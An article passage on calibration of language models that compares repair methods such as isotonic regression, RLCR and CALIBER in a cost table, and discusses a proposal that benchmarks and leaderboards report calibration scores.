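2. Train towards the correct answers, with a penalty for confidence that differs from the accuracy of its bin.

This version had an ECE of 5 to 10%. Xiao and colleagues attribute the higher error to an accuracy threshold above which a model cannot be perfectly calibrated. But a model that is right 83% of the time could keep its answers and give each one a confidence of 83%, which would make its ECE zero. The trade-off they observed is therefore better attributed to the training method than to a limit on accurate models. Using the penalty alone doesn't solve the problem either, since it reduced a model to random guessing, with almost no calibration error but only 25% accuracy.

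### Comparing the costs

| Repair | Labelled questions | Access needed | Evidence on new kinds of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic regression | About 50 to 1,000 | Confidence only | Needs refitting when accuracy at a given confidence changes |
| DACA and SupportCal | None | Option probabilities and a base model | Fitted to unlabelled questions from each task |
| Asking for several guesses | None | Text only | Still overconfident on SimpleQA |
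| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | 3,000 | Model weights | ECE of 2 to 7% on other lettered questions |
| RLCR | 20,000 | Weights and a reinforcement learning run | ECE rose from 3% to 21% |
| CALIBER (7B) | 30,000 | Weights and a reinforcement learning run | ECE rose from 3% to between 8 and 30% |

A hospital that uses a commercial assistant for one narrow task could label a few hundred cases and fit a calibration curve. It would then know how often to trust the assistant, but not necessarily which answers to check. A developer has more options. For example, results from RLCR suggest that a developer can include a proper scoring rule in the reward with little loss of accuracy. None of these methods has been shown to keep calibration error low on every kind of question an assistant might receive.

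### Reporting calibration as standard

Developers have little reason to make even a small sacrifice for calibration, because their published results leave it out. In September 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense proposed that every benchmark result include a calibration score beside the main one, that leaderboards add a column for it, and that reviewers treat a missing calibration score the way they treat missing training settings. Benchmarks could adopt this proposal and also penalize wrong answers in the main score.

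Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also argue that calibration matters within research. Developers use language models to grade other models and to write training data, and an overconfident model can pass on its errors in either role. Reports would have to state which kind of confidence they measure. Researchers still have not agreed on how to define confidence or correctness for essays and other open-ended text. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense see no reason to delay reporting calibration on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code.

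The choice of score would matter once developers competed on it. In one method in the CALIBER comparison, the model stated its confidence only before reasoning. With the 30-billion-parameter model, this method had an ECE of 0.023, but its AUROC was 0.508, almost chance. On a leaderboard, it would rank second of seven by ECE but fifth by Brier score.
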